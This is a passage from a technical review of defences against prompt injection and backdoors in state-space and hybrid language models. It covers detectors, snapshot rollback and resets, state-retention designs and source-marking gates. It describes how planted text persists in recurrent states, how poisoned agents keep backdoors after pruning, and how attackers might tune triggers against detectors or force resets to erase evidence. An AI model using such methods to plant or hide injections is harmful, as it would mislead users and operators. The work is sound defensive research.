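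Le Mercier and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector finds).

| Attack strings in the test | F1 for tokens (%) | F1 for documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All familiar from training | 95.9 | 99.3 |
| One unfamiliar, average of 15 tests | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| Group of five unfamiliar, average of 3 tests | 79.2 | 91.6 |
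| Hardest unfamiliar group | 78.7 | 82.2 |

The second row is weak evidence about new attacks, because those tests also include the 14 familiar strings, and correct answers on the familiar strings can hide errors on the new one. The researchers also chose the threshold separately for each test, using the test data. An operator cannot do that for an attack nobody has seen, and according to the paper, a threshold tuned on known strings will miss more of the new ones.

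False alarms also matter because most résumés are clean. In the tests, a third of the documents contained an attack. With familiar strings, the published precision and recall imply that CLASP wrongly flags about 0.4 per cent of clean documents. If one résumé in 1,000 were doctored, it would flag about four clean résumés for each doctored one. For the hardest group, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent. Semicolons, dashes and the pronoun "I" are among the most common causes of false alarms, and Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review every flag.

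Because of how the strings were labeled, CLASP may have learned to detect text about forgetting more than text that damages the state. Most of the strings labeled harmless reverse the message of an attack string, and one is a fake answer saying that the earlier content is safe and permanently kept. A nearly identical fake answer also lowered Mamba's accuracy in the earlier search for triggers. CLASP is also not meant to catch every prompt injection, and it could miss a plain instruction on page one that doesn't mention lost memory.

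CLASP processes 1,032 tokens per second with one GPU and 32 processor cores, or 129 with a single core. At the higher speed, it checks a typical résumé in just over a second, but a million-token input would take about 16 minutes. The paper reports GPU memory use of under 4 gigabytes. Mamba's 2.8 billion parameters would fill 5.6 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, so the reported figure presumably relies on compressed weights.

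Le Mercier and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, who know about the detector and write text to evade it. They also did not test optimised or multilingual strings, or any documents other than résumés. They acknowledge that an attacker could use CLASP's scores to refine a trigger until it evades detection.

Parmar proposes defending against delayed backdoors by monitoring the protected model's own state. The monitor would raise an alarm when the state changes abruptly but the input does not. Parmar aims to catch 85 per cent of delayed triggers with at most 5 per cent false alarms, but has not tested whether the monitor can do this. In principle, a backdoor could avoid the alarm by holding a constant value in one channel until a later token makes the model read it. The output would then change without an abrupt change in the state.

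### Defences against a poisoned agent

Someone who downloads a finished model may have no poisoned data to search and no suspicious text to scan. Huang and colleagues tested three defences for this situation on the DreamerV3 agent from TrojanWorld, in the task of spinning an object with a finger. The defender had clean experience but knew neither the magenta sphere nor the target action.

Fine-Pruning removes units that stay inactive on clean input, then retrains the model on clean data. SHINE uses explanations of the agent's decisions to find features linked to a trigger, then retrains the agent to rely on them less. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and filters the input for it. The errors in the table measure how far the agent's action is from the attacker's, so a successful defence would raise them. An unpoisoned agent has an error of about 0.92 in both columns.

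| Defence | Return without trigger | Error while sphere is visible | Error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Fine-Pruning, 5% | 646 | 0.025 | 0.395 |
| Fine-Pruning, 15% | 614 | 0.026 | 0.534 |
| SHINE | 438 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Neural Cleanse | 653 | 0.019 | 0.007 |

Only Fine-Pruning made a difference, and it weakened persistence without removing the backdoor. The agent still took almost exactly the attacker's action whenever the sphere was in view. The average errors after the sphere was removed would fit an agent that continued this behaviour for about 46 more steps at 5 per cent pruning, or 34 at 15 per cent, and then reverted completely. They would also fit a mixture of episodes in which the effect lasted and episodes in which it vanished at once.

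Persistence may be more fragile because a visible sphere renews the signal at every step, but once the sphere is gone, the signal has to survive each update without being renewed. Huang and colleagues did not test pruning and retraining separately, so it is unclear which caused the damage. They also did not try resetting the recurrent state after the sphere was gone. A reset would clear anything the state still held, but the backdoor is in the weights, so the next sphere would trigger it again.

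### Removing an injection that the model has already read

An injected instruction does not change the model's weights, so an operator who finds the passage can hope to remove its influence completely. Deleting the passage from the conversation is not enough, because the model has already incorporated it into its state.

Subtracting a planted passage's contribution to the state does not work. In a single Mamba layer, software that had recorded every decay factor could calculate what remained of the passage and subtract it. But the layers above have already received inputs that reflect the passage, and those inputs determined their later updates. To be sure the passage's influence is gone, the operator must reset the state, restore a snapshot from before the passage, or reprocess the text without it.

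Suppose a system saves a snapshot every 1,000 tokens, an injection occupies tokens 3,400 to 3,449, and the operator discovers it at token 6,200. The snapshots at 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 all contain the injection's influence, so restoring the latest one would bring it back. The last clean snapshot is at 3,000. From there the model processes tokens 3,001 to 3,399 again, skips the injection, and continues with tokens 3,450 to 6,200. That makes 399 + 2,751 = 3,150 tokens, compared with 6,150 if it started from the beginning. The operator should also delete the three contaminated snapshots.

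A transformer can keep its cache entries for the first 3,399 tokens, because no token's entry depends on later text, but it must recompute the 2,751 entries after the injection. In *HiState*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that text after an ordinary edit also cannot reuse its old cache, even if its own wording is unchanged. If an operator deleted only the injection's 50 entries, later entries could still carry its influence, which is how Dobre and colleagues' masked image kept working. In this example, recurrence adds only 399 tokens of recomputation.

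Neither procedure removes what the model wrote under the injection's influence. If the injection affected a reply at token 5,000, reprocessing the conversation feeds that reply into the new state or cache. The operator has to delete or regenerate such replies and check any notes an agent saved in external memory.

### Snapshots in serving systems

Serving systems, the software that runs models for many users, already store snapshots for another purpose, *prefix caching*, which avoids reprocessing the opening text that many requests share. *Marconi* (2024), which describes an early system of this kind for hybrids, calls the reuse of recurrent states "all or nothing" because a recurrent layer can resume only from a state that covers exactly the shared text, whereas an attention layer can reuse its cache up to any point.

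SGLang, the serving software that PyTorch describes, keeps its snapshots in a tree organised by text. For each new request, it finds the snapshot that matches the longest stretch of text from the start of the request, copies it into memory reserved for that request, and updates only the copy. To speed up generation, a system can also draft several tokens ahead and then check them. SGLang gives each drafted token its own copy of the state and keeps the copy for the last token it accepts, so rejected drafts don't affect the state it keeps.

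The designers chose exact matching for speed, but it also helps security. If an application resends the whole conversation without the injected passage, the text matches the tree only up to token 3,399, so the software cannot reuse any state that contains the injection, and clearing is automatic. The risk is greater in applications that keep one running state and send only the new text.

Snapshots take up memory, which limits how often they can be saved and so whether a clean one is available nearby. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one snapshot of a 4-billion-parameter model takes up about 49 mebibytes, as much as the cache entries of some 1,500 tokens, and gives SGLang's default interval as 8,192 tokens. At that interval, the example above has no snapshot before the injection, so the model must process all 6,150 tokens. Pan and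 colleagues calculate that, for a 9-billion-parameter model, snapshots every 1,024 tokens over a 32,000-token text would take up 1.6 gigabytes, more than the 1.1 gigabytes of its KV cache.

When memory runs out, systems often discard the least recently used snapshots. These tend to be the early ones, which are also most likely to predate an injection. *PrefixChain* (2026) reports a test in which Marconi's policy kept an average of 86 snapshots for 128 active sessions. Pan and colleagues avoid discarding old snapshots by moving them to solid-state drives. They estimate that loading a snapshot takes about 11 milliseconds from a drive and less than 1 millisecond from ordinary memory.

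Another approach is to save the inputs to the recurrent layers. *FrontierReplay* (2026) points out that these inputs, together with an earlier state, are enough to rebuild any later state without rerunning the attention layers. In the example, this could reduce the compute needed to process tokens 3,001 to 3,399. It would not help with the tokens after the injection, because their saved inputs already reflect it.

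Liu and colleagues go further and rebuild the state from only a recent stretch of saved inputs, reasoning that older ones have mostly decayed. Three hybrids kept between 91.4 and 100 per cent of their usual performance on long-text tests. These models evidently needed little of what their recurrent layers retained from the early text, at least while their attention layers could still read it. The method would not fully remove an old injection, because the KV cache still contains it. The saved inputs can also carry traces of the injection, because they come from layers that had already processed it. Liu and colleagues measured speed and quality but did not test resistance to attack.

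### Resets and session isolation

A running state that outlives a conversation could carry planted influence from one user to another. Parmar imagines a security team whose analysts share one Mamba model that reads network logs continuously. An attacker who can submit log entries uses them to disturb the shared state, and the model then overlooks the attacker's activity when analysts query it. Exact prefix caching would not cause this, because a request reuses a cached state only if its own text begins with all the text that produced that state.

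Parmar proposes giving every user and session a separate state and resetting it to the model's initial state when the session ends, or after at most 30 minutes without activity. The system would log each reset and store a hash of the state, a short fingerprint that changes if the state does. High-risk applications would run each session in its own process. The hash cannot restore the state or reveal its contents. An investigator could replay the logged text and compare hashes, but only if the software reproduces every calculation exactly. In December 2025, the SGLang team listed this capability, called deterministic inference, as future work for hybrid models.

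None of these measures has been tested in an experiment. Parmar sets targets for them, such as no detectable leakage in 1,000 adversarial pairs of queries and a reset within 5 milliseconds, and names contamination between sessions as a priority for later study. The paper says this group of defences is validated by one result, in which tight-coupling regularisation cancelled the effect of optimised perturbations, but that regularisation changes how a model is trained and involves no isolation or reset. The unchanged output may also mean that the model had stopped using its input, and Parmar doesn't report the regularised model's accuracy.

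Resetting the recurrent state to its initial values by definition removes anything it held from earlier text, so tests should check whether a given system resets everything. A hybrid model also needs its KV cache cleared, because otherwise the attention layers can still read the injection. Even after a full reset, the planted content returns if the application resends the old conversation or a summary written under the injection's influence.

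A reset removes useful context along with the injection. The model loses the user's request, the documents it has read and the developer's instructions, including any safety rules. Systems often keep a snapshot from just after the system prompt, and restoring it preserves the developer's instructions. If the prompt in the example were 500 tokens long, this would still discard 2,899 tokens of clean text that could have been kept by restoring the snapshot at 3,000 and recomputing the clean tokens after it. A 30-minute limit would also clear the state when a user goes to lunch in the middle of a task.

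A model that monitors a continuous stream can miss intrusions if its state is reset regularly. An intrusion spread over several hours may be recognisable only from events on both sides of a reset. Parmar lists forced resets among the possible attacks because they can erase evidence of what the attacker did earlier. Keeping the original input in a separate log would preserve that evidence without leaving it in the state.

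## Architectural changes that limit what planted text can do

Developers can also change the model's layers, which detectors and resets leave as they are. Some changes control how long a recurrent state retains text, and others mark for the model which text comes from an untrusted source. Researchers have tested source marking against attacks, but only in transformers. The retention changes are newer to security, and their designers had other goals.

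### A channel that never forgets

The recency theorem limits an early token's influence through the largest decay factor in a layer. Wang and colleagues get round the limit by fixing the decay factor of one state channel at 1 and that of another at 0, while the rest vary as usual. They call this *polarisation*. If uₜ and wₜ are what token t writes to the two channels, their contents pₜ and qₜ follow

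pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + uₜ

qₜ = wₜ

The channel p holds the sum of everything written to it since the start, and q holds only the current token's contribution.

The purpose of q is to stop the states at different positions from becoming too similar. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two states in a text of T tokens differ by at most 1 − a^(T−1) times the largest difference between the writes, where a is the smallest decay factor. If a is close to 1, the states are hard to tell apart, and stacking layers makes this worse. If a = 0, this bound no longer forces the states to be similar.

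To test polarisation, Wang and colleagues trained small Mamba models to read a list of key-value pairs and return the value for a given key. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Fixed decay factors | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 |
| None | 4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 54.7 |
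| 1 and 0 | 4 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 |

The average over the three list lengths rises from 72.1 per cent for the ordinary two-layer model to 93.4 for the polarised four-layer one.

Wang and colleagues ran attacks only on models without polarisation. In one attack, they replaced 25 or 47 per cent of an image's pixels with pixels from another class. SSMs classified the image as that other class much more often when the replaced pixels came last than when they came first, whereas a transformer did about equally well in both cases. Wang and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that this bias towards recent input does not depend on the weights, and that training a model to obey its system prompt may therefore not cure it. The exponential form of the limit holds for any weights, but its rate depends on them, and *Stuffed Mamba* found trained heads that lost almost nothing over 8,000 tokens.

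A channel with a decay factor of 1 should resist hidden-state poisoning in one respect, because no later token can shrink what it holds. An attacker could still outweigh the old content with large writes. This is an inference from the update rule.

### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In Kimi Delta Attention, a single number β controls both how much old content a token erases and how much new content it writes. In Gated DeltaNet-2, Hatamizadeh and colleagues replace β with an erase gate b, which has an entry for each channel of the key, and a write gate w, which has an entry for each channel of the value. All entries lie between 0 and 1. The rule is

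Sₜ = (I − kₜ(bₜ ⊙ kₜ)ᵀ)DₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜ(wₜ ⊙ vₜ)ᵀ

where Dₜ is a diagonal matrix of decay factors. A token can now write a lot while erasing little, or the reverse. If every entry of both gates equals β, the rule reduces to KDA's.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained recurrent models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. In one test, the models had to retrieve one of several labelled statements from a text of 4,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet-2 succeeded in 37.8 per cent of cases, compared with 28.0 for KDA and 27.8 for Gated DeltaNet. But when the task was to retrieve a single hard-to-compress value from a text of the same length, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 31.8 per cent and Gated DeltaNet scored 60.6. In a hybrid with 31.6 billion parameters and a few full attention layers, changing only the recurrent layers from KDA to Gated DeltaNet-2 raised the average benchmark score from 61.3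 to 62.7, so the state's update rule evidently matters even when attention can read the whole text.

Separating the gates has the side effect that erasing can make the state larger, which is directly relevant to persistence. This can happen when b ⊙ k, the direction along which the erasing step reads old content, differs from k, the direction along which it subtracts that content. For example, one column of the state might be (−1, 2), with k = (0.707, 0.707) and b = (1, 0). The step reads −0.707 and subtracts that multiple of k, which gives (−0.5, 2.5). The column is now 14 per cent longer, although nothing new was written.

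Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) prove in *KDA+* that such gains can accumulate without limit, and they observed the growth in practice. When they trained Gated DeltaNet-2 models on sequences of 64,000 tokens, 3 of 8 pretraining runs and 4 of 8 post-training runs broke down numerically. They then replayed a sequence from one failed run, kept the writes of the first 64 tokens and set all later writes to zero. The state should have faded, as it did in KDA and Gated DeltaNet, but in Gated DeltaNet-2 it kept growing.

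In that model, the trace of the first 64 tokens became stronger with distance, but this does not mean that the model remembered them better. In the original run, nearly all of the state's magnitude ended up in a single direction, which leaves little room for information about the tokens' content. An attacker might search for text that causes such growth, but Zhang and colleagues studied training failures and did not test this.

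Their remedy is to read and subtract along the same direction. With u = √b ⊙ k, the KDA+ rule is

Sₜ = (I − uₜuₜᵀ)DₜSₜ₋₁ + (uₜ + rₜ)(wₜ ⊙ vₜ)ᵀ

rₜ = √(1 − dₜ²) ⊙ (kₜ − uₜ)

where dₜ contains the decay factors. In the example, the column becomes (−0.5, 2), which is shorter than before. Without new writes the state can never grow. The extra term r restores some of the writing that a small erase gate would otherwise suppress, and allows more of it where old content decays faster. If no value vector is longer than V, the size of the state after T tokens is at most V√(3T/2).

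Zhang and colleagues compared recurrent models with 1.6 billion parameters on RULER, a collection of long-text tests. At 128,000 tokens, KDA+ averaged 11.6 out of 100, KDA 10.0 and Gated DeltaNet-2 4.8. Among hybrids of similar size, KDA+ scored highest at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it scored about the same as Gated DeltaNet-2, and β-Guard, a different fix for Gated DeltaNet-2, scored highest. The main comparison used one training run per model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The main experiments on Gated DeltaNet-2 and KDA+ measured language modelling, reasoning and retrieval, and none used planted text.

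### Better retention for both sides

Slower forgetting preserves early instructions from both developers and attackers. Suppose a system prompt ends at token 300, an attacker's planted sentence is at token 2,000, and the user asks a question at token 20,000. In a channel with a half-life of 5,000 tokens, the system prompt retains 6.5 per cent of its contribution and the planted sentence retains 8.2 per cent. With a half-life of 50,000 tokens, they retain 76 and 78 per cent. The longer half-life removes most of the relative advantage that the planted sentence had from coming later, but it also makes the planted sentence's remaining contribution more than nine times as large.

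Gated DeltaNet-2 and KDA+ compute their new gates from the current token's representation, which does not reliably identify who wrote the token, so the gates do not solve this problem. Training might teach a model to write less to its state when text looks suspicious, but an attacker can make text look harmless. State-offset Tuning avoids the problem for the developer's own adaptation by adding a learned vector at every step, but it does not change how quickly planted text fades. To favour trusted text in general, the model needs information about the source of each token.

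### Marking every token with its source

An application usually has a record of whether a passage came from its developer, its user or a web page. Many chat systems give the model this information through special tokens at the boundaries between passages. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that only a few tokens then carry the information, which is likely to weaken over a long text. They instead mark every token by adding one of four learned vectors to its embedding (the vector that represents it) before the first layer. The four vectors stand for system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output.

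Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions and then attacked it with four kinds of injection at the end of the data. With segment embeddings, the model resisted 66.4 per cent of the attacks, compared with 50.6 per cent with special tokens alone. For injections that followed a fake answer, the figures were 40.4 and 7.2 per cent. The model's general ability hardly changed. They acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

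*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees instead of adding a learned vector. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and replaces each pair (x₁, x₂) with (−x₂, x₁). The word "delete" in a web page thus enters the model as a different vector from "delete" in an instruction. The rotation is fixed, so the only training is the ordinary fine-tuning that teaches the model what the two versions mean.

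Across six transformers, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark of injected instructions and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another, though Llama 2 7B hardly improved on the second. When Zverev and colleagues left only the injected words' embeddings unrotated, the model followed the injection almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation itself caused part of the reduction.

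They also tested segment embeddings and found almost no benefit over special tokens combined with a prompt that explained which text was data. In later layers, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data about as well without segment embeddings as with them, while the rotation stayed easier to detect. This could explain the weaker results, although the two groups also used different models and training set-ups.

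### Gates inside attention

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, mark sources inside the attention layers. Each token gets one of three labels: trusted for the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output, untrusted for the output of tools, and template for the formatting of the chat. Every attention head has a small table of learned numbers g, with an entry for each combination of labels. When token n attends to the earlier tokens j, the head's weights are

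a = softmax(qKᵀ / √d + log σ(g(cₙ, cⱼ)))

where q is the query, K contains the keys, d is their length, c is a token's label, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Adding log σ(g) to a score multiplies the weight by σ(g) before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a trusted and an untrusted token would each get half of the attention, gates of 1 and 0.1 change their shares to 91 and 9 per cent.

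The rest of the model stays unchanged, so training adjusts only 18,432 parameters in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each training example pairs a response that obeys the user with one that obeys an injected instruction. SecAlign, the main rival defence, trains on the same examples but adjusts 38 million parameters.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections against agents that use tools, attacks written in advance never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, with or without a defence, so they could not be used to compare the methods. Shilov and colleagues also used RL-Hammer on this benchmark, which trains a second language model to write injections and rewards it when they work. The attacker has access only to the target's responses. The table gives success rates in per cent on goals that were not in the attacker's training. Each row is a separate attacker, and the columns are versions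 of GPT-OSS-20B.

| Attacker trained against | Undefended | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 95 | 27 | 5 |
| SecAlign | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| Heads of Security | 89 | 46 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87 | 31 | 2 |

The highest rate against Heads of Security was 10 per cent, compared with 97 per cent against the undefended model and 85 per cent against SecAlign. On Llama-3.3-70B, the highest rates were 1 per cent against Heads of Security, 99 per cent against the undefended model and 82 per cent against SecAlign.

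The 10 per cent figure came from an attacker trained against SecAlign, which did better than one trained against Heads of Security. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the second attacker succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. An attacker that starts with an easier target and later switches to Heads of Security might exceed 10 per cent.

A white-box test, in which the attacker can use the model's weights, used 50 rounds of automated research to improve an existing attack, Claudini, specifically against Heads of Security. The gates did not prevent the attack, but reaching a 50 per cent success rate took about 2.6 to 3.6 times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign.

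The next table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on knowledge questions (the other two tests). The prompt included solved examples in every row except the last.

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | ASIDE | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8 examples | 95.6 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| MMLU, 5 examples | 82.3 | 54.4 | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, 5 examples | 68.3 | 59.4 | 52.1 | 67.2 |
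| MMLU-Pro, no examples | 72.0 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 72.3 |

Heads of Security stays close to the undefended model, partly because the tests labelled the whole prompt as trusted, so the gates on untrusted text had nothing to act on.

Tasks in which an agent reads tool output are a better test of how much these changes harm performance, and the results are mixed. On AgentDojo, one such benchmark, the gates cut attack success against Llama-3.3-70B from 23.1 to 0.9 per cent and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 36.2 to 52.4 per cent. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, they cut completion without an attack from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent. ASIDE did far worse on GPT-OSS-20B, which largely lost the ability to call tools. A model with gates may also flag fewer of the attacks it ignores. When asked to summarise emails and flag injected instructions, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11 per cent of the instructions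 without the gates and 3 per cent with the gates.

SecAlign had the side effect of making early instructions last too long. In three-turn conversations where the second turn included outside data, Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign completed that turn's task only 43 per cent of the time, and often kept answering an earlier request instead. With Heads of Security, completion stayed near 100 per cent.

In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) mark both embeddings and attention. They add a learned source vector to each token and a learned bias to the attention scores, which strongly discourages the model's own output from attending to outside text. They report near-zero attack success and robustness to white-box attacks aimed at the defence. Their model is also a transformer.

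### What attention gates would miss in a hybrid

A recurrent layer has no score for each earlier token, so an attention gate has nothing to reduce. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fit linear attention directly and would need a different gating mechanism. In Jamba, seven of every eight layers are recurrent. Gates on the remaining layers would limit what a trusted token reads from an untrusted one through the cache, but the untrusted text would still have changed every recurrent state. Later trusted tokens would read those states and pass on information from the untrusted text under a trusted label.

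The attention layers probably protected Jamba's recall from plain triggers, but a gate on those layers does not guard the recurrent state. That could matter because, in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the recurrent layers in their hybrids determined what attention looked up. A planted instruction in the state might therefore redirect a query even if a gate hid the instruction's own entry in the cache. This is an inference that none of these works tested.

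A *source-dependent write gate* could close the route. In Mamba, the software could multiply the step size of each token by a factor ρ that depends on its label, so that

Δ′ₜ = ρ(cₜ)Δₜ

with ρ = 1 for trusted text and a smaller value for untrusted text. In a channel with A = −1, setting ρ = 0.1 for a token with a step size of 2 would leave 82 per cent of the old content in place instead of 13.5, and cut the weight of the new input from 0.865 to 0.18. Such a gate would limit both planting and overwriting. Reducing only the write would not be enough, because an untrusted passage could still erase the user's request. In Gated DeltaNet-2, the equivalent would be to multiply both gates by ρ and raise the decay factors to the power ρ.

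There is evidence that the individual parts of this design would work, but not that the whole would. Yarden and colleagues showed that step sizes alone can decide whether a model retrieves an entry, so these gates are strong enough to matter. *MaBERT* (2026) describes a version of the same problem without an attacker. Padding, the filler that software adds to make texts equally long, can accumulate in an SSM's state and degrade the representation of real words, and some hybrids block those updates. Agents' external memories already check a note's source when storing it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) cites one system that records a note's origin at that point and carries it through the agent's own summaries, with no successful attacks reported across eight models.

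Marking the embeddings might achieve part of this without a new gate. Zverev and colleagues note that their rotation suits any model that begins with token embeddings, including Mamba, and the model could learn to adjust its step sizes in response. But that response might appear only in later layers. In Yarden and colleagues' models, the step sizes took roughly ten layers to fully reflect a word placed beside the right phone-book entry to mark it as relevant, while the early and middle layers mattered most for retrieval. Feeding the label directly into each layer's gate would avoid the delay.

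The drawback is that a model often has to remember untrusted text to summarise it or answer questions about it. The gates that Shilov and colleagues trained suggest a compromise, since most heads attended less to untrusted text while a minority attended more. A recurrent layer could similarly reserve some channels for trusted text and use the others for the document. If one of the reserved channels had a decay factor of 1, it would retain the developer's instruction indefinitely without directly recording a planted one.

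Even then, the separation would be incomplete. The model has to read the document's channels to use their contents, and what it reads becomes part of the representations of later trusted tokens, including its own replies. Those tokens can write to the reserved channels in higher layers. A fair test would be to train one hybrid with only attention gates and another with both attention and write gates, then have an adaptive attacker plant instructions at several distances from the user's question.
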